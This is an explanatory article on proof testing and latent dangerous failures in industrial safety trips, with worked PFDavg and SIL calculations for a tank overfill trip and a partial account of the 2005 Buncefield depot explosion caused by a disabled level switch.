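# Proof testing, diagnostic coverage and latent dangerous failures in safety systems

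## How a safety device can be broken without anyone knowing

A safety system is equipment that stays idle while a plant or machine runs normally and acts when something goes wrong. For example, a shutdown valve closes when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high, and a smoke alarm sounds when a room fills with smoke. In the process industry, which includes oil, gas and chemical plants, the equipment is usually a chain made up of a sensor, a controller that compares the sensor's reading with a limit, and a final element, such as a valve or relay, that brings the plant to a safe state. Engineers often call the whole chain a trip. A demand is an occasion when the trip must act.

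Demands on safety devices are rare, and *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) puts the common range at between one in 10 years and one in 10,000 years. This makes trips hard to keep in working order. When a pump that runs all day fails, the flow stops, a temperature rises, and somebody goes to look. A shutdown valve normally stays open, with the product running through it. If it seizes open, the product still flows and operators in the control room see nothing unusual. The fault is discovered when somebody tests the valve, or when the pressure rises and the valve fails to close.

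### Safe and dangerous, detected and undetected

The international standards distinguish dangerous failures from safe ones, as Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. A dangerous failure prevents or hinders the safety action, while a safe failure triggers it when it isn't needed. The same fault can be either, depending on what the device is supposed to do. For example, a valve that sticks open has failed dangerously if its task is to close, but safely if its task is to open.

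A failure classed as "safe" can still cause harm. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) point out that a needless shutdown loses production, may force the plant to burn off gas, and is followed by a restart that has its own hazards.

Whether anything reveals the failure is a separate matter. A detected failure is one that an automatic check picks up, or that shows itself in normal operation. A household smoke alarm can supply an example of every combination:

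| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | The smoke sensor fails, and a self-check makes the alarm chirp | The horn fails, and the alarm looks the same as ever |
| **Safe** | The sensor drifts towards a false alarm, and a self-check lights a fault lamp first | The sensor drifts, and the horn goes off at night with no smoke |

The false alarm at night counts as undetected because no check caught the fault before the horn sounded, though everyone in the house then knows about it. The dead horn is much worse, because nothing reveals it until somebody presses the test button or there is a fire. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, or latent failure, and write its rate as λDU.

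Designers can make some latent failures safe or detectable. One of Lundteigen's examples is a relay that needs current to stay in its normal position. If the power fails, the relay drops out and the plant shuts down, so a power cut becomes a safe failure instead of a dangerous one. Another is a sensor whose signal never falls to zero in normal use. A reading of zero then points to a wiring fault, which would go unnoticed if zero were a normal reading.

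### Diagnostic tests and proof tests

Redesign does not remove every latent failure, so people or automatic tests have to look for the rest. A diagnostic test is an automatic check that the device or its controller runs on itself, often every few seconds or every day. According to Hauge and colleagues, such tests typically find a lost signal, a reading that has drifted or gone out of range, or a valve in the wrong position. A controller can also compare two sensors that measure the same thing and flag a disagreement. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that these checks reveal. Manufacturers usually estimate it by analyzing the device's parts and the ways they fail.

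Diagnostics find faults quickly, but only some kinds. A self-test can confirm that the controller is running and the wiring is intact, but it cannot easily confirm that a valve which has not moved for a year would move now. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, call it almost impossible to reveal a valve's failures by diagnostics while the valve is open. Hauge and colleagues note that much also depends on whether a detected fault shuts down the plant automatically or only raises an alarm that an operator must act on.

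A proof test checks much more of the device than diagnostics do. At set intervals, technicians make the device do what it would have to do on a demand. For example, they apply a high pressure to the sensor and watch whether the valve closes. Closing a shutdown valve fully often means stopping part or all of the plant, which is expensive, and each stop and restart adds some risk. Plants therefore run proof tests no more often than every few months, and often only once a year or less. Diagnostics detect some failures within seconds or days, but a failure left for the proof test may stay hidden for most of a year.

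### How the risk grows between tests

Engineers can calculate what that delay costs. Suppose that latent failures occur at a constant rate of λDU per hour. The assumption suits the middle of a device's life, after the early manufacturing defects have come out and before wear sets in. If the device works at time zero, the chance that it has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−λDU · t)

Lundteigen gives one failure in a million hours as the usual order of magnitude for λDU, with test intervals from some months to a few years. The product λDU · t then stays well below 0.1, and for values that small the curve is almost a straight line:

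F(t) ≈ λDU · t

At time T a technician carries out a proof test. Assume the test is perfect, meaning that it reveals every latent failure, causes none, and leads to a repair that leaves the device as good as new. (Real tests fall short of this, which adds to the risk.) The chance that the device is in a failed state drops to zero, then climbs at the same rate as before until the next test. On a graph, this makes a row of identical sloping teeth, which engineers call the sawtooth curve.

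A demand can arrive anywhere along a tooth. The usual measure is therefore the average height of the curve, the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg:

PFDavg ≈ (1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ λDU · t dt = (1/T) · (λDU · T² / 2) = λDU · T / 2

If a device has a λDU of one failure per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), λDU · T is 0.00876. The average probability that the device fails on demand is half that, 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. The straight-line approximation is accurate enough here, giving 0.00438 where the full exponential gives 0.00437. If demands come once in ten years, the device can be expected to miss one roughly every 2,300 years. Testing every six months or using a device with half the failure rate would halve the probability.

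Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that PFDavg can also be read as the share of time during which a device cannot act. In the example, this averages 38 hours a year. The actual figure is zero in nearly all years, but when a yearly test does find the device dead, it has been dead for about six months on average.

Lundteigen and Rausand also calculate that a device with a λDU of two failures per million hours and a yearly test would go about 56 years, on average, before its first latent failure. A site with 25 such devices would find one roughly every two years. A clean record for a single device is therefore weak evidence that its failure rate is low. Even if the true rate were five times higher than they assume, the device would still have about a 40% chance of going ten years without a latent failure.

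Diagnostics shorten the time a failed device is out of action. In some of Brissaud and Oliveira's worked cases, a detected failure takes 24 hours to repair on average. A failure that stays hidden until a yearly test disables the device for an average of 4,380 hours, over 180 times as long. Simple calculations therefore often ignore detected failures, but this is valid only if repair is prompt or the plant stops while it waits for the repair.

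The average understates the risk late in the test interval. Just before a test, the chance that the device is in a failed state is λDU · T, twice the average. In the example, this is 0.0088, or about 1 in 114. The device is therefore much more likely to fail on a demand the day before a test than on one the day after.

### Safety integrity levels and the main standards

The standards divide PFDavg into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below it. The bands here apply to devices that face no more than about one demand a year:

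| Level | PFDavg | Demands for each failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For devices that must act more often or continuously, as in much machinery and railway signalling, the standards instead use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

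The device with a PFDavg of 0.0044 falls within SIL 2. A device with twice its failure rate also does, with a PFDavg of 0.0088. But its chance of being in a failed state rises between yearly tests, passing 0.01, the upper limit of the band, after about seven months and staying above it for the last five months before each test. Hauge and colleagues point out that the average can meet a target that the peak exceeds. The device still complies because the standards set the limit for the average.

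Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, adds that a SIL is more than a range of probabilities, since a higher level also brings stricter rules for hardware layout, software writing, procedures and tools. Some industries rule out SIL 4, the highest level, as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions comply with it.

The parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts in any industry, from the first risk analysis through design and operation to scrapping. Manufacturers use it to certify their products. The standard grew out of a dispute about using computers in safety systems. Plants had built their trips from simple relays, and when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers distrusted them, partly because a software fault could lie hidden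 until an unusual condition triggered it. IEC published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. By June 2026, the final draft of a third edition of the software part was ready for formal approval.

IEC 61511 adapts these rules to the process industry. Its main users are plant owners and the engineering companies that assemble trips from products already certified or proven in use. It also covers how they operate those trips afterwards. ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the safety-related controls of machinery. It was already widely used when IEC published IEC 62061, a machinery standard closer to IEC 61508, and designers may choose either.

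### Random and systematic failures

A calculated PFDavg does not account for systematic failures, a large class caused by mistakes in design, installation, procedure or maintenance. These failures recur whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody corrects the mistake. Random failures come from wear or chance, as when metal fatigues, a contact corrodes or a component burns out. Good design and maintenance make them rarer but cannot eliminate them, and over many devices they occur at a rate that engineers can estimate.

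Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector that works perfectly but may never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place. Hauge and colleagues add cases from process plants: a trip that technicians left in override after maintenance, a sensor cut off from the pipe by a closed isolation valve, and a shutdown valve whose actuator is strong enough to close it in a test but not against the full pressure of a real emergency.

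IEC 61508 requires a calculation only for random hardware failures. It deals with systematic failures through rules for specifying, designing, checking and maintaining the system. Under the standard, λDU · T / 2 therefore counts only random failures. This restriction makes sense. A badly placed detector has no failure rate in the ordinary sense because it was useless from the first day, and how often technicians make such mistakes varies from site to site.

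However, Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the main contributor to failures in service, and notes that manufacturers leave them out of their published rates. Hauge and colleagues report that predicted failure rates are often ten or more times lower than the rates plants see in operation, and they name the missing systematic failures as an important reason. Their method departs from the standard by including systematic failures in λDU as far as the data allow. This seems better for estimating the actual risk, although the resulting figure is less certain.

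Suppose a technician forgets to switch the trip back on after one in every hundred yearly tests, and nobody notices until the next test. This mistake adds 0.01 to the average probability of failure on demand, more than twice the 0.0044 from random failures. Testing more often would not reduce the 0.01 if the error rate per test stayed the same.

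## Calculating the reliability of a tank overfill trip

A storage tank that fills from a pipeline will overflow if the flow doesn't stop in time. An overfill trip guards against this with a level sensor near the top of the tank, a logic controller, and a shut-off valve in the filling line that closes when the controller cuts power to the valve. The three parts are in series, meaning the trip works only if all three do.

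The failure rates used here are illustrative. They are round numbers of a realistic size and belong to no particular product. The usual unit for such rates is the FIT, one failure per billion device-hours, so a valve with one latent failure per million hours has a λDU of 1,000 FIT. Suppose that technicians test every part once a year and that the tests are perfect. The formula λDU · T / 2 then gives:

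| Part | λDU | PFDavg | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | 300 FIT | 0.0013 | 22% |
| Logic controller | 50 FIT | 0.0002 | 4% |
| Shut-off valve | 1,000 FIT | 0.0044 | 74% |
| Whole trip | 1,350 FIT | 0.0059 | 100% |

Adding the three probabilities slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts the rare times when two parts have failed at once. Here the overlap is less than 0.00001. The trip would fail on about one demand in 170, which puts it in SIL 2.

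The valve usually contributes the most to such a sum. It is an assembly of three devices: a small solenoid valve that releases compressed air, an actuator whose spring can then move, and the shut-off valve that the spring closes. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves, points to the assembly's many springs, seals, linkages and bearings, any of which can wear or bind. Self-tests also reveal few of these faults while the valve is open. Kriescher compared four industry databases and found dangerous failure rates for the assembly from about 200 to 2,500 FIT. The 1,000 FIT in the example is therefore plausible, but a real valve's rate could be five times lower or two and a half times higher.

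*Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification Calculations* (Bridges and Thomas, 2012) works through one exception, a high-level trip that stops a compressor motor. The final element only has to switch off the motor, and the level sensor contributes 0.025 of the total of 0.039.

### Tests that miss some failures

A real proof test misses some failures. Technicians may close the valve during a plant shutdown and see it reach the end of its travel, yet a damaged seat could still let liquid through. The valve might also jam when closing against full flow, which the test did not include. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, mention tests that skip the impulse lines, the narrow pipes between the process and the sensor, which can block.

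Proof test coverage (PTC) is the share of latent failures that a given test can reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen include it in the calculation by splitting the device into two imaginary ones in series. The first has only the failures that the test can reveal, at a rate of PTC · λDU, and technicians find these within one test interval T. The second has all the others, at a rate of (1 − PTC) · λDU. These stay hidden until a demand exposes them or until somebody replaces or fully overhauls the device, after a time L. Each imaginary device has its own sawtooth curve, and the two averages add:

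PFDavg = PTC · λDU · T / 2 + (1 − PTC) · λDU · L / 2

*Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* (Stewart, 2017) gives a typical coverage of about 70% for a test that only confirms that a valve can close fully. If the example valve has this coverage, a yearly test and an overhaul every ten years, the failures that the test detects contribute 0.7 × 0.0044 = 0.0031, and those it misses contribute 0.3 × 0.0438 = 0.0131. The total is 0.016, which is only SIL 1, whereas a perfect yearly test gave 0.0044 and SIL 2. The 30% of failures that the test misses account for about 80% of the risk because they disable the valve for an average of five years instead of six months.

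This is why more frequent testing hardly helps. Testing every quarter cuts the first term from 0.0031 to 0.0008 but leaves the second unchanged, for a total of 0.014. Even hourly testing would leave a total of 0.0131, above the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. A better test or an earlier overhaul lowers the total much more. A yearly test with 90% coverage gives 0.0083. With 70% coverage and an overhaul every five years, the total is 0.0096, just within the SIL 2 limit.

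The hidden failures also make the valve less reliable each year. Shortly before the ten-year overhaul, the probability that it has failed reaches 0.032, or about 1 in 31. Green and Bell tabulate how imperfect yearly tests raise the average probability of failure. At 70% coverage, the average is 2.2 times the perfect-test figure over five years and 3.7 times over ten. At 50% coverage, it is 5.5 times over ten.

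Ten years is a fairly short time between overhauls. *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) gives 15 to 20 years as typical and 30 to 40 years, the life of the plant, as the worst case. With 20 years between overhauls, the example valve has a PFDavg of 0.029.

Incomplete proof test coverage affects the sensor and the controller less. *Safety: Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg* (Merten, 2025) gives typical coverages of 85% to 95% for a pressure transmitter, 95% to 99% for a logic controller and 50% to 95% for a valve. With coverages of 90% for the level sensor, 95% for the controller and 70% for the valve, the whole trip has a PFDavg of 0.019 over ten years, and the valve's share of it rises to 85%.

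Stewart made a similar comparison for a high-level trip with a certified transmitter, controller and valve assembly over a 25-year life. The idealized calculation overstated the risk reduction by a factor of 8.5. Stewart changed several assumptions at once, including the quality of maintenance and the two hours the trip is out of action during each test, but coverage probably had the largest effect. In the formula, 70% coverage alone multiplies a valve's average probability of failure on demand by 0.7 + 0.3 × 25, or 8.2, over 25 years of yearly tests.

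### Partial stroke testing

Full closure stops the flow, so many plants test it only at planned shutdowns. A partial stroke test moves the valve through typically 5% to 20% of its travel while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve is not stuck and the solenoid and actuator respond.

Kriescher describes several ways to limit the movement. Technicians can fit a mechanical stop, such as a collar or a jack, but the valve then can't close on a real demand until they remove it. An electronic positioner can move the valve to a set point and back, recording the travel time. In a simpler arrangement, an operator holds down a switch that cuts power to the solenoid, and lets go when the valve moves. If the operator holds it too long, or the solenoid fails to reset, the valve may close completely and shut down the plant.

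Rausand and Lundteigen show how to estimate the coverage of a partial stroke. They divide a valve's latent failures into types and judge how much of each type the test can reveal:

| Failure | Share of latent failures | Portion that a partial stroke can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
| Starts to move but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
| Starts to move too late | 16% | 100% |
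| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying across and adding the products gives 65%. They then multiply this by 0.89, a score for how far the plant can trust the test result, to get a coverage of about 58%. The entry for slow closing is debatable because, as Kriescher points out, a partial stroke can time only the first part of the travel and so cannot verify the closing time. Without credit for slow closing, the coverage would fall to 43%.

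Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, provide general formulas for combining partial tests with full ones. In their model, each partial test reveals a share E of the failures, and a full test reveals everything and restores the device to new. For a single device, the chance that it is dead at time t, after a last partial test at time s, is approximately

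λDU · (t − E · s)

The term E · s is the credit for failures that the partial tests have cleared. Suppose that the tests are T₀ apart and that every nth one is full. Averaging over the whole cycle gives

PFDavg ≈ E · λDU · T₀ / 2 + (1 − E) · λDU · n · T₀ / 2

This has the same form as the PTC formula, with the full-test interval n · T₀ in place of L. If the full test were perfect, quarterly partial strokes with 58% coverage would cut the example valve's PFDavg from 0.0044 to 0.0025. A plant could instead keep PFDavg at 0.0044 and stretch the full-test interval from one year to about two. Rausand and Lundteigen describe both uses, the first to improve safety and the second to save money. They warn that partial strokes wear parts such as the solenoid, and that failures to close or seal completely may become more common if full tests are done less often.

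The full test also misses some failures, so a realistic schedule has three levels. Gabriel and colleagues model these as frequent partial tests, less frequent proof tests, and a complete renewal at the end. For the example valve, quarterly partial strokes reveal 58% of failures, the yearly full stroke raises this to 70%, and the other 30% stay hidden until the renewal at ten years. The PFDavg is 0.0006 + 0.0005 + 0.0131, or about 0.0143. Closing the valve fully every quarter gives a similar 0.0139 but is far more disruptive, and neither schedule reaches SIL 2.

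Partial strokes also change the coverage of the full test. In the example, partial strokes leave 420 of the 1,000 FIT hidden, and the yearly full stroke then reveals 120 of those. It therefore covers 29% of the remaining failures, whereas the same test without partial strokes covered 70% of the original 1,000 FIT. A worked case in exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing* gives almost the same result, 28%. An engineer who applied 70% to the remaining 420 FIT would count some of the same failures twice.

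Brissaud and colleagues also asked when the partial tests should be done, using a fire-prevention system that needs any two of its six oxygen sensors to work. Three evenly spaced partial tests between yearly full tests cut its PFDavg from 0.0103 to 0.0021. Moving the same three tests later in the year, to about months 5, 8 and 10, reduced it by another 10%. Later tests help because the sensors are redundant. The system fails only when five of them have failed at the same time, which is most likely late in the year. For a single valve, their approximate formula gives the lowest PFDavg when the tests are evenly spaced.

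### The best test interval

So far each test has cost nothing in safety. But if technicians test the trip while the tank is filling, they usually have to bypass it, and it can't act until they finish. Call this downtime τ. A test every T hours then disables the trip for a fraction τ / T of the time. Leaving coverage aside for the moment, the average becomes

PFDavg ≈ λDU · T / 2 + τ / T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. The minimum is where the slope is zero:

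λDU / 2 − τ / T² = 0, so T = √(2τ / λDU)

For the example valve and a two-hour test, the best interval is √(4 / 0.000001), or 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks. Latent failures and test downtime then contribute 0.001 each, for a total of 0.002. A yearly test gives a total of 0.0046. A weekly test gives 0.012, because the trip is out of service for two hours of every 168.

Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the same result with the average repair time per test added to τ. Whether the formula applies depends on what the plant does during the test. If filling stops, or someone watches the level, ready to close another valve, the downtime adds little or no risk and is no longer a reason to test less often. Wear and the chance that the test damages something would still be reasons.

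Imperfect coverage lengthens the best test interval a little, because each test reveals fewer failures for the same downtime. PTC · λDU replaces λDU under the square root, which raises the interval from 2,000 to about 2,400 hours at 70% coverage.

### The floor set by errors made during tests

A test can also leave the trip disabled, as when a technician forgets to remove the bypass. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a high-level switch was out of action after its test and the tank overflowed. Let p be the chance that a test leaves the device disabled until the next one. The average becomes

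PFDavg ≈ λDU · T / 2 + τ / T + p

More frequent tests do not reduce p, because they produce more errors that each last a shorter time. The best interval therefore does not depend on p, and the lowest achievable average is √(2τ · λDU) + p. With the one-in-a-hundred error rate from the previous section, this is 0.002 + 0.01, or 0.012. The error alone prevents the valve from reaching SIL 2, even if the test reveals every failure.

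Putting everything together for the example valve, with 70% coverage, a ten-year overhaul, two-hour tests and a p of 0.01:

| Test interval | Failures the test reveals | Test downtime | Failures the test misses | Errors | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0031 | 0.0002 | 0.0131 | 0.0100 | 0.026 |
| 2,400 hours | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0131 | 0.0100 | 0.025 |
| One month | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.0131 | 0.0100 | 0.026 |
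| One week | 0.0001 | 0.0119 | 0.0131 | 0.0100 | 0.035 |

Switching from yearly testing to the best interval lowers the total by only about 6%, while halving the error rate would lower it by 19%.

Errors of this kind also matter most in more elaborate models. McWilliams and Martz (1981), in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, modelled standby systems in nuclear plants with four kinds of mistake, each at a nominal rate of one in a hundred: failing to return the system to service properly, passing a failed system at a routine test, repairing it badly, and failing to find a fault that an alarm had announced. The first mistake had the largest effect on the best test interval and clearly reduced the best achievable availability. The other three hardly reduced it, provided that the plant adjusted its test interval. An earlier version of the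 model, in *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval*, shows that the plant should test less often if technicians often leave a working system disabled after a routine test, but more often if they often overlook a failed one, since the next test is another chance to notice the failure.

For p, Bridges and Thomas use 0.02 for each step that can go wrong, which they describe as about average at the process plants that Bridges's consultancy had visited over ten years. Their compressor trip has three such steps: reopening the sensor's isolation valve, removing the bypass and calibrating the sensor. These add 0.06 to the 0.039 from hardware, giving a total of 0.099, which is barely within SIL 1.

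Their second example has three level sensors, any two of which can trip the compressor. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.008 from hardware alone, which is in SIL 2, but 0.063 with human error included, which is in SIL 1. Redundancy helps less than expected because the same technician usually services all three sensors on the same day. Bridges and Thomas assume that somebody who leaves one isolation valve closed has a 51% chance of leaving the second closed too, and then a 76% chance of leaving the third closed. The chance that all three are left closed is therefore 0.0077, compared with 0.000008 if the errors were independent. Servicing the sensors on different shifts removes most of this risk, but the trip still does not reach SIL 2 because one forgotten bypass can disable all the sensors at once. Bridges and Thomas prefer to eliminate the bypass from the design, but concede that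 this is rarely possible in a plant that runs continuously.

The figure of 0.02 is uncertain. It comes mostly from one consultancy's experience, with some support from data on relief valves, and Bridges and Thomas ask for more industry data. It also rests on the assumption that a forgotten bypass lasts until the next test, though an operator might notice it the next morning. But even a tenth of their rate, 0.002 per step, would add 0.006 to the probability of failure of a trip with three such steps, about as much as random failures contribute in the overfill trip under perfect tests.

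### Where coverage figures come from

The result depends heavily on PTC, yet few plants can measure it. Kriescher collected published PTC estimates for the same test, a full stroke with the plant shut down that times the valve's closure but doesn't check for leakage. The estimates range from 35% to 90%. With a yearly test, the example valve has a PFDavg of 0.030 (SIL 1) at the lowest estimate and 0.0083 (SIL 2) at the highest.

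The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of failure. At least two of the low estimates assume that the valve must shut tightly, so every leaking seat counts as a dangerous failure that the test misses. Kriescher argues that tight shut-off is often unnecessary for safety, and that companies require it in their standards without considering what the trip needs to do. For an overfill trip, a valve that leaks a trickle may be good enough, since the tank then fills slowly and operators have time to act. A plant that decides in advance to accept such leaks can claim higher coverage for the same test. It must also leave them out of λDU, or it will claim credit for finding failures that the test cannot reveal.

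The most detailed way to estimate coverage is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). exida, a consultancy that developed the method, asks for every part of a product what happens if the part fails, whether automatic diagnostics would detect the failure and, if not, whether the proof test would. It then adds up the failure rates to calculate the coverage. The procedure is systematic. exida also calls it accurate, but that depends on the failure rates used for individual springs and seals. Kriescher finds that there is no standard database of these rates and that experts disagree about them.

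Manufacturers often print the result in a product's safety manual. Kriescher warns that the printed figure commonly assumes a leakage check that plants leave out, so an engineer who copies it claims too much. Other estimates come from checklists. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, the score of 0.89 for trust in a partial stroke test comes from ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has analysed how the test equipment can fail. A "no" still earns half the credit, so a plant that answered "no" to every question would score 0.5, which seems generous.

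Kriescher proposes a fuzzy inference system, which turns graded judgements such as "likely" into numbers. Its coverage estimates differed from the FMEDA's by up to 3% for full strokes and up to 22% for partial ones, and Kriescher concludes that plants could double both test intervals. But the model encodes expert knowledge, so it can make judgements more consistent without showing that they are right. Doubling the intervals on this evidence alone looks premature.

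Test records offer a more direct check. In the oxygen-sensor example, Brissaud and colleagues count 16 failures found by three quarterly partial tests and 35 found by the yearly full test. The partial tests covered nine of the twelve months, so they estimate E as (12/9) × (16/51), or 0.42. The same counts also give the failure rate, which Norway's offshore operators likewise estimate from test results. But the method assumes that the full test finds every remaining failure. Failures that neither test can reveal are not counted, so ordinary records cannot show the coverage of a plant's most thorough test. Measuring that coverage requires taking old valves apart or studying those that failed on a real demand.

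A high PTC also doesn't mean that a device is good. exida compares two products with 100 FIT of dangerous failures each. In the first, diagnostics detect 10 FIT and the proof test finds 72 of the other 90, a PTC of 80%. In the second, diagnostics detect 90 FIT and the same proof test finds only 2 of the other 10, a PTC of 20%. Diagnostics and the proof test together miss 18 FIT in the first product but only 8 FIT in the second.

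### The dispute over simplified formulas

Many engineers still calculate with λDU · T / 2 and assume perfect tests. According to Kriescher, early editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 overlooked coverage, later editions require it but give little guidance, and many plant operators leave it out. exida says that people who understand proof tests never use simplified equations like this, and that those in Part 6 of IEC 61508 are for information only. Stewart, who works for exida, recommends software based on Markov models, which calculate the probability that a device is in each of several working and failed states.

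Gabriel and colleagues, who work for two chemical companies and an instrument maker, agree that assuming perfect tests is too optimistic but want to keep the formulas simple. Elaborate models take time and need trained reliability engineers, whereas any company can put a formula in a spreadsheet. They therefore add coverage to the simplified equations, building on a method from Part 6 of IEC 61508. They also reported that German industry bodies were preparing standard ranges of coverage for common tests. Kriescher's review includes values from one of these bodies, NAMUR, which combined manufacturers' analyses with user experience and fault databases.

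Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, describe another option, a Norwegian approach that adds a fixed probability for failures that no proof test reveals. This suits a fault present from the first day, such as an actuator too weak to close the valve against full flow. The PTC formula is better for damage that builds up over the years, such as valve seat wear.

The evidence favours Gabriel and colleagues on the narrow question of method. Brissaud and Oliveira used four methods, from approximate equations to large simulations, to calculate the PFDavg of a single device tested every six months with 90% coverage over an eight-year life. All four results lay between 0.0074 and 0.0075, a difference of less than 1%. With the same failure rate and a perfect test, λDU · T / 2 gives 0.0030, so ignoring the 10% of failures that the test misses would understate the PFDavg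 by a factor of 2.5. The approximate equations were less accurate for devices with high failure rates and 70% coverage, where they overstated the PFDavg by up to 28%.

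## Buncefield, 2005: a high-level switch disabled after its test

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, had an overfill trip similar to the one in the worked example. A level switch near the top of the tank should have sounded an alarm and closed valves on the incoming pipelines. On 11 December 2005 it did neither, because the lever that technicians used to test it had disabled it. The main account of the causes is *Buncefield*, which the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority published in February 2011, after the criminal trial. The Authority consists of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales.

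### The night of the overflow

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. Petrol began to flow into it from a pipeline at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. A gauge measured the level and sent it to a screen in the control room. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the reading stayed the same while the petrol kept rising. The gauging system's three high-level alarms all depended on that reading, so none could sound. Supervisors were used to filling tanks until an alarm sounded. They had one screen for more than 20 tanks, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others.

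The level switch was independent of the gauge and sat above the alarm levels as a last safeguard. It failed to respond, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. At the pipeline's rate of about 550 cubic metres an hour, roughly 1.4 million litres, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, had entered since the gauge stuck. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

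There was no wind, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and warned the staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The industrial estate next door was nearly empty so early on a Sunday. The judge later said that tens or even hundreds of people might have died on a working day, according to *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation* in the trade magazine SHP.

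### The switch and its test lever

TAV Engineering made the switch, and a contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, fitted it on 1 July 2004. On a demand it should have worked like this:

1. The petrol lifts a lid that floats on its surface inside the tank.
2. Near the top, the lid meets a weight hanging from the switch and raises it.
3. As the weight rises, so does a magnet inside the switch.
4. The magnet reaches a reed switch, a pair of thin metal contacts that respond to a magnet, and the contacts change over.
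5. The alarm sounds and the pipeline valves close.

Nobody wants to fill a petrol tank to the brim for a test, so TAV put a lever on the head of the switch that moved the magnet by hand. It had three positions:

| Lever | Effect on the magnet | State of the switch on Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Raises it to the contacts | Alarm sounds, as in a test |
| Level | Leaves it free to rise with the weight | Ready to act |
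| Down | Stops it from rising | Disabled |

The lever had a lower position because the same type of switch could also guard against a tank running too low, and a tester would lower the lever to imitate a falling level. The position had no use on a high-level switch. With the lever lowered, internal stops kept the magnet below the contacts, however far the petrol lifted the weight.

Only a padlock kept the lever horizontal. Without it, gravity and the hanging weight pulled the lever down. Motherwell's staff installed the switch without a padlock, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering and the site was already secure. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the people who later tested the switch left the lever either down or unsecured, so that it could fall. In both cases the switch was disabled, and nothing in the control room looked different.

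### How the errors built up

TAV's first switches with a built-in test, from 1987, had a small plate instead of a lever. A notch held the plate in place, and the padlock only made it more secure. In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with a larger lever that was easier to reach, needed fewer parts and was simpler to make, but had no notch. TAV ran several studies to confirm that the new mechanism did the same job as the old one, but never carried out a full failure mode and effects analysis, the method from which the FMEDA descends. Such an analysis would have had to consider a missing padlock and a lever in the wrong position.

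TAV's instructions told testers to put the lever back and relock it but gave no reason, and TAV's documents described the padlock as a security measure. The instructions covered moving the lever in both directions without clearly warning that one of them disabled a high-level switch. Motherwell never obtained the information it needed from TAV, so it could not pass that information on to the depot.

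The next errors came with the replacement of 2004. The depot's operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), asked for new switches on Tanks 911 and 912, where the old ones had failed. HOSL supplied no design data. Motherwell drew up the order from its own records of earlier purchases, and TAV did not ask what the switches were for. Everyone treated the job as like for like, although the old and new switches differed in several ways:

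| | Old switch | New switch |
|---|---|---|
| Part that senses the level | Large displacer | Small weight |
| Means of testing | Pull cord, added on site | Lever on the head |
| Contacts | Single-throw | Double-throw (change-over) |

Anyone comparing the switches side by side could see the first two differences. HOSL's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment with something different, but nobody carried one out.

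The change from single-throw to double-throw contacts did the most damage, because it made a fallen lever a latent failure. In a single-throw switch set up as TAV intended for alarms, the magnet normally sits beside the contacts and holds them closed. A high level moves the magnet away and the contacts open. Lowering the lever also moves the magnet away, so a lever left down would set off the alarm and somebody would have to put it right. In the double-throw version, the magnet normally sits below the contacts and rises to them when the level is high, so lowering the lever has no effect on the circuit.

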